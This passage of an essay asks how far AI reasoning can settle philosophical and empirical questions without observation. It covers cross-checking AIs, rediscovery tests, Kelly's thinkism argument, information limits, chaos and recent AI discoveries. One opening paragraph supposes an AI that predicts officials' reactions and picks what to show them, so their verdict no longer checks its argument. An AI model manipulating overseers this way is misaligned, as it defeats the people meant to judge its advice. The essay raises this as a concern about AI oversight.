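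The debaters might also be too persuasive. Carlsmith imagines an AI that knows which answer people will give depending on how it presents a question. The officials might favour the patient after seeing his photograph, and the waste store after reading an imaginary letter from the future victim. If the AI can predict this and chooses what to show them, their verdict isn't an independent check on its argument.

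### Whether independent systems agree

Bentham's Bulldog would also check whether different AIs reach the same answer. How strong this evidence is depends on how often the AIs are wrong and whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose five AIs each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they all give is right about 88% of the time. If they learned from the same texts and so always give the same answer, their agreement adds no evidence, and the answer is right only 60% of the time. If the question is misleading and each AI has only a 40% chance of being right, an answer that five independent AIs all give is right only about 12% of the time.

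AIs from different companies learn from many of the same books and websites, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Five AIs trained only on European texts from 1700 would probably have agreed that women should not hold public office. Agreement would be stronger evidence if developers made the AIs as different as possible, for example by training them on different philosophical traditions or giving them Shulman's different rules for forming beliefs.

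A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them more if they kept agreeing with each other and with people who had reasoned in a protected setting. Their answers could differ, as long as each model rated the others' as acceptable. Dai replied that the models might all fail on some class of problems that nobody had thought of yet, and so nobody would test. That is hard to rule out, but it is just as hard to rule out for human philosophers, so it is no reason to prefer their answers to an AI's.

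If several very different AIs were excellent at everything people could check, but still disagreed about the patient and the waste store after centuries of subjective thought, this would be some evidence that reasoning doesn't settle the question.

### Rediscovering arguments that people found later

People could also test whether an AI can rediscover important philosophical arguments. For example, they could train one only on texts written before 1963, when Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and ask it whether that theory is correct. If it came up with similar counterexamples, it would have found an important argument that it couldn't have copied from him. After several successes like this, philosophers would have good reason to take its criticisms of their current theories seriously.

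In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a similar test in machine learning. They asked recent models to invent a technique as good as one published by people that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, even though the models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result based on a single technique, and it is weak evidence of how AIs would do in a subject without experiments.

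The main difficulty is making sure that the AI doesn't already know the answer. In a discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one commenter suggests giving a model only a later paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as much as it can. An older model, trained before the paper existed, gets the same test to show how much can be guessed from those details alone. If the newer model does much better, it has probably seen the paper.

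Even a strict cut-off date can leave strong hints in the training texts. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock and happens to get the right time. An AI trained on texts from before 1963 could have read this, and would only need to notice that it was a counterexample to the standard account of knowledge. An earlier cut-off would make the test fairer but give the AI less text to learn from.

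A person would also have to judge whether the AI's argument was as good as the historical one, whereas Owen and Bye could measure how well each technique worked. The test also rewards an AI for finding what later persuaded philosophers. If they were persuaded of something false, an AI that avoided their mistake would get a lower mark. Carlsmith likewise points out that people can observe where philosophers come to agree, but not whether they are right.

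Rediscovery is a better test of an AI's ability to refute theories than of its ability to establish them. Most readers can see the problem with a theory once somebody has stated a good counterexample, but philosophers have agreed on few positive answers, so there are few for an AI to rediscover.

### Acting on an answer that nobody can confirm

None of these methods is nearly as reliable as a proof checker, but together they could provide reasonable evidence. Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several of them and trusting the answers they agree on. Suppose an AI had an excellent record in checkable fields, had rediscovered several important arguments, and had reached the same conclusion as other AIs with very different training. The officials would have better reasons to trust its advice than they usually have with a human philosopher. But they could still reject one of its premises, and the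 AI could not prove that they were mistaken.

One reader of the essay predicts that a superintelligent AI will tell people that moral realism is false, and that philosophers such as the author will refuse to accept it. The philosophers might be stubborn, or they might have noticed a mistake that the AI missed. Other people would find it hard to tell which without a better way to check the AI's answer.

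How much evidence people need also depends on what happens if the answer is wrong. Carlsmith points out that people make philosophical mistakes all the time and still carry on. He worries most about mistakes that become permanent, such as letting AIs manipulate people because nobody had worked out what counts as manipulation.

If the officials treat the patient today, later governments will still have almost two hundred years to find the money to seal the waste store, but the patient will die if the money goes to the store now. The officials could therefore follow the AI's recommendation without first deciding whether its philosophy was right.

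## Questions that need observation or experiment

Before the officials choose between the dying patient and the waste store, they need to know how likely the store is to leak. That is an empirical question, meaning that its answer depends on how the world is. If nobody had measured how fast these drums corrode in this soil, even an AI that had read everything published about steel drums and wet soil might be unable to say whether they would last two hundred years.

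### Kelly's case against thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, introduced the word "thinkism" in 2008 on his blog, The Technium. *Thinkism* quotes a forecast that within hours of its arrival, an AI smarter than a human would learn to design proteins that fold into useful shapes and would email orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier would deliver the parts of a tiny machine that could build better ones. Kelly himself expects "not much" to happen the next day.

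He argues that the forecast is wrong to treat intelligence as a substitute for observation and experiment. Nobody knows exactly how cells age, and even the most intelligent reader couldn't learn it from the scientific literature, because the answer isn't there. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly makes two complaints. One is that information is missing, which permanently stops an AI that can only think. The other is that experiments take "calendar time", which slows down even an AI with its own laboratory. Thinking faster wouldn't shorten a three-year study of ageing in mice. A simulated mouse could age faster, but somebody would have to check the simulation against real mice, which age at their usual pace.

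He accepts that AI will speed up science and expects it to ask questions that no human would. A shorter post on The Technium, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that solving problems also takes imagination and perseverance. This argument is less convincing, since an AI could have plenty of both.

Part of the forecast has since come true. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. This made a great many later experiments unnecessary, but AlphaFold 2 had to learn from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that people had measured over about fifty years.

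### Discoveries hidden in old data

In *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, Michael Anissimov points out how slow people can be to use what they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. People made lenses at least 2,700 years ago but took more than two thousand years to build a microscope. Anissimov suspects that scientific breakthroughs may need less information than we think.

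A 1986 discovery supports him. Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that fish oil made blood flow more easily in some medical papers, while others reported unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. Researchers had not connected the two. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment purely from reading, but this was only a promising guess until a small trial three years later found that it helped some patients. An AI that had read every medical paper could look for millions of such connections in a day, but it would also need trials to test them.

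Yudkowsky (2008) makes a much bolder claim through a story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. They stop after about seven weeks, when they have sent a picture of around four million bits. Almost everyone clever on Earth works on it. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth, physicists have equations for an alien universe that predict the new picture almost exactly. The aliens are slow and not very bright, and humanity eventually outwits them.

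The humans in the story stand for a fast AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the available observations. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely explanation.

A story can't show that this is possible, and this one includes a good example of the limit that Kelly describes. After years of work on the first picture, two theories remain. Either the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it comes from a simple rule for updating cells on a grid, like the ones Stephen Wolfram studies. The best minds on Earth can't decide between them by thinking, but the first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to decide.

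### What the data can't settle

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked on AI at Amazon and Google, uses the term "maximum inference" for the most that anyone could conclude from some data. If someone tells us only that they have three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence could work out the sex of the third, because the statement doesn't contain it. More data, such as a family photograph, might help.

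Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit to how much can be learned from a given amount of data. One additional bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of *N* equally likely hypotheses therefore takes, on average, at least log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, which is the number of times one has to halve *N* to reach 1.

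For example, suppose an insulin pump has stopped working, and the fault is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 parts. An engineer who tests one part at a time will need about 512 tests on average. A better engineer tests half the parts together, then half of whichever group contains the fault, and so on, and finds the fault in ten tests. Since log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 is 10, no method that uses yes-or-no tests can average fewer.

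Anissimov guessed that a higher intelligence might need only ten experiments where a lesser one needed a thousand, and in this example the reduction is nearly that large. But more intelligence doesn't reduce the number further, and an AI that thought a million times faster than the better engineer would still need ten tests.

He also mentions a 42-pixel portrait of Napoleon that half the people in a study recognised. The portrait contained about 168 bits, more than enough to pick one person out of a million, which takes only 20 bits. People could recognise it because they already knew what Napoleon looked like.

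An ordinary photograph contains millions of bits, so a question is rarely unanswerable because there are too few bits. More often, the bits are irrelevant to the question. Three frames of a falling apple are enough to calculate its acceleration. But over such a short fall, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity differ by less than one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The frames might lead a brilliant mind to think of Einstein's theory, but they would give it no reason to prefer that theory to Newton's.

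Probability theory makes this exact. To compare two theories, A and B, we start with how plausible we found each before seeing the data, and then update:

odds of A against B after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If two theories make all the existing data equally probable, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds between them, however long anyone thinks. Thinking could still reveal that one theory contradicts itself, or that the two disagree about an old observation nobody had thought to check. A reasoner could also favour the simpler theory, as Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner does, but that preference is already included in the odds before the data are considered.

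The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the same reasoning twice and was right only the first time. Uranus wasn't moving quite as Newton's theory predicted, so he proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune on the first night. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so in 1859 he proposed another unknown planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity, which needed no extra planet. Le Verrier's reasoning was just as good the second time, and only observation showed that his conclusion was wrong.

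Mercury is also a good example for Yudkowsky's side. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* stresses that these measurements were old. Careful thinkers could use them to tell that Einstein was right before the 1919 solar eclipse provided a new test. A good enough mind might therefore have found general relativity in the 1860s. But it would have had to consider the theory more plausible than an unseen planet, soon after an unseen planet had turned out to explain Uranus's orbit.

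How close people already are to inferring all they can from the available evidence probably depends on the subject. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which leaves little to improve once the ball is nearly a sphere. Everyone is already at the limit on the question about the siblings, but people had the measurement of Mercury's orbit for 56 years before they found the right explanation for it.

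### Why weak evidence takes so many observations

Some questions have only two possible answers but still need thousands of observations. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. The answer fits in one bit, but a single flip provides on average only about 0.00007 bits of information about it, because the two kinds of coin land heads almost equally often.

Researchers often plan experiments with a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing one that is. At these error rates, the standard test of the coin takes about 19,600 flips:

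(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 19,600

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates, 0.25 is the variance of a single flip, and 0.01 is the difference between 50% and 51%. If the difference were half as large, the test would take four times as many flips.

A better method can reduce the number, but only so far.

| Method | Flips needed |
|---|---|
| Standard test, which looks for a bias towards either heads or tails | 19,600 |
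| Best test with a fixed number of flips, if the coin must be either fair or 51% heads | 15,500 |
| Best test that stops once the evidence is strong enough | On average, 6,700 if the coin is fair and 9,500 if it isn't |

Abraham Wald developed the last method during the Second World War. In 1948 he and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no method with the same error rates takes fewer flips on average. A superintelligence that only watched flips couldn't improve on the method. It might do better by scanning the coin and calculating from its centre of mass how it would land, but the scan would also be an observation.

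At one flip a second, 19,600 flips take about five and a half hours, or more than 600 subjective years for the fast AI. Medical trials have the same problem on a larger scale. To detect that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 51%, researchers need about 39,000 patients in each of two groups. An AI can't replace these patients with more thinking, but researchers can treat them all at once, so a large trial need not take longer than a small one.

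### Fewer and faster experiments

Kelly's critics mostly agree that even a superintelligence would need experiments, but they argue that it would need fewer and spend less time waiting. According to the speed-up formula, reducing experiments and waiting would help more than thinking even faster.

One way to save time is to find a quicker test of the same theory. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* points out that a civilisation with satellites could test general relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks, without waiting for an eclipse. Another is to make the experiment smaller. Anissimov suggests dropping a diamond grain the size of a cell in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A weight takes about 3.4 seconds to fall the height of the tower, and in that time a grain could fall a tenth of a millimetre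 about 750 times. He also describes a machine that runs 1,536 chemical experiments at once.

People can sometimes work around a question without answering it, and this is often sensible. According to the same companion page, engineers programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, so the satellites would work whichever was right.

AI has already reduced the number of experiments needed in biology. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the proteins Claude designed for a set of 15 targets worked. In *Arc Discoveries*, Collison describes a method for designing antibodies with success rates of up to 22%, and expects it to let researchers test perhaps a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory has to test about 3,000 designs if each has an independent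 one-in-a-thousand chance of working, but only 14 if the chance is one in five. But Claude's success rate varied from 90% on some targets to 0% on others, and people had to test the designs to find out the rate for each target.

Observations can also become much cheaper. According to OpenAI, the first essentially complete human genome cost roughly $3 billion to sequence, and one now costs a few hundred dollars. This ten-million-fold reduction is larger than the assumed speed-up in thinking.

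Some experiments are hard to shorten. If a treatment at age 40 is supposed to keep people healthy at 80, the obvious trial takes 40 years. Researchers might use a change in the blood as an early sign of success, but first they would need to know that it predicts health at 80. They could perhaps find out quickly by testing blood samples frozen decades ago, but without such samples they might have to wait.

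### An enzyme found in a database

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Other people had already sequenced the DNA and put it in databases, so the search itself counts as work done by thought alone.

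*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 sessions by AI agents, which narrowed the database to about 200,000 groups of enzymes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed, "by eye", a repeating pattern that resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

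Anthropic's scientists then tested the system in a laboratory and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not yet shown that the enzyme was active or that it did anything with those RNAs. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the company's experts didn't know what the system was for.

So the AI found the system by thought alone, but nobody had worked out its function. This fits Kelly's argument, but it doesn't show that only an experiment could reveal the function. Biologists first inferred CRISPR's function from existing data. Japanese researchers came across its repeats in 1987 without knowing what they did. In 2005 three groups compared the DNA between the repeats with sequences in databases and found that some of it matched viruses. This suggested that bacteria used CRISPR to recognise viruses that had infected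 them before, and an experiment on yogurt bacteria confirmed it in 2007. A better mind might likewise guess the new system's function from existing data, but a laboratory would then have to check the guess.

People also dispute how much of the discovery was Claude's. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing matching research with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't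 see them. Whoever deserves the credit, the discovery came from studying existing DNA sequences.

### A medical AI that chooses its tests

Doctors can't diagnose most patients by thought alone, because the answer may depend on a blood test nobody has done yet. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced MAI-DxO, a system that decides which questions to ask and which tests to order. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, explains that several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, proposing and debating diagnoses, and that the system weighs how much each test is likely to reveal against its cost.

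Microsoft compared the system with general practitioners and other generalist doctors on simulated cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Microsoft's AI diagnostic orchestrator also chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The better engineer has a similar advantage in finding the faulty part of the pump, because a well-chosen test rules out more possibilities at once, so fewer tests are needed.

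The comparison somewhat favors the AI because Microsoft left out the specialists and teams of doctors who usually handle cases this hard. The 83% also can't all be due to choosing tests well. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, which presumably also know more medicine and interpret results better.

In a simulation, somebody has already done the tests, and the AI only has to ask for the results. Real patients may forget their symptoms or refuse a biopsy, and some test results take days. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the benchmark study didn't establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study of the system with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

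### Forecasts in chaotic systems

Some questions would remain open even if an AI could measure anything. One may be whether a fly can suffer, if even a complete theory of its brain would not settle this. Others are about how chaotic systems will behave, since tiny initial differences in them grow exponentially.

A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. Starting from 0.301 gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, which is still close. But after eight steps the first sequence is at 0.8 and the second at 0.056. Each step doubles the error, so someone who measured the starting number to within a millionth would know almost nothing about where the sequence was after 20 steps. Measuring it a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 20 steps.

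In general, if errors double in a time *D*, the forecast stays useful for about

*D* × log<sub>2</sub>(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Errors in weather forecasts double roughly every two days. If the starting error is a hundredth of the largest acceptable one, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. At that rate, measuring the atmosphere a million times more precisely would add another 40 days. Thinking a million times faster would extend the forecast only if the forecaster had been failing to use the measurements properly.

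For the real atmosphere, even 40 extra days is far too optimistic. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so errors in them grow faster and then spread to the larger systems. Each time forecasters halve the distance between their measurements, they gain less time than before, and the total gain never exceeds a fixed limit, as in Walsh's example of ½ + ¼ + ⅛. Edward Lorenz described this possibility in 1969. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. The best forecasts at the time were useful for about ten days.

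That estimate may be too low. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model to fit the weather that followed, and its forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. This method can't predict future weather, because it requires knowing what happened later. The model also may not reproduce the small eddies that make errors grow quickly. But if the result holds for the real atmosphere, better measurements could improve forecasts more than meteorologists had thought.

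In a chaotic system, the AI doesn't know the starting point exactly, and the error grows as it computes more steps. This limit differs from Wolfram's computational irreducibility, where the AI knows the rule and the starting point and only has to do the computation. The AI can still predict a chaotic system's averages well. It can't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but it can be fairly confident that July will be warmer than January.

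Human affairs may be just as hard to forecast. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) quotes a thought experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein in which the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The 20th century would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion also quotes, think people are already close to the limit of how well such things can be forecast. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

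There is some evidence that most people are well below it. In a forecasting tournament that Sotala describes, the best amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. They had no special expertise in most of the subjects, and much of their advantage came from considering the possibilities more carefully. So poor reasoning limited the average participant more than chaos did. An AI might do better than the best amateurs, but even a perfect reasoner would eventually face the same problem as the weather forecasters.

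Some events may be unpredictable even in principle. Physicists can predict that half the caesium-137 atoms in a waste store will decay in about 30 years, but they know of no measurement that would reveal when a particular atom will decay.

### Facts that have left no trace

Questions about the past can be just as hard. Nobody knows what Christian Goldbach had for breakfast on the day he wrote to Euler. An AI could read his surviving letters, study what people ate in Moscow in 1742, and conclude that some foods were more likely than others. If nobody recorded what he ate, another million years of thinking probably wouldn't narrow the answer further.

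Many different pasts can lead to what looks like the same present. If a bath is at an even 38 °C, for example, the thermometer doesn't show whether somebody ran the hot or the cold tap first. An AI that knew all the laws of physics and had a thousand thermometer readings couldn't tell either.

As far as physicists know, physical processes never completely destroy information. The light that left Goldbach's window that morning may still carry a faint trace of what was on his plate. But that light is now about 284 light years away, and nothing can catch up with it. The rest of the information has spread among so many molecules that no one could hope to put it back together.

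Declaring a fact unknowable is still risky. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element produces its own pattern of spectral lines, which allowed astronomers to identify elements in starlight. Joseph von Fraunhofer had recorded such lines in sunlight in 1814, so some of the evidence was already available when Comte wrote, but people needed laboratory experiments to learn what the lines meant.

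Scholars once had little hope of reading many of the scrolls that Vesuvius turned to charcoal in AD 79, because unrolling them destroyed them. By early 2024 researchers had used X-ray scans and machine learning to read several columns of Greek text inside a scroll that was still rolled up. An AI could not have found the ink until somebody scanned the scroll.
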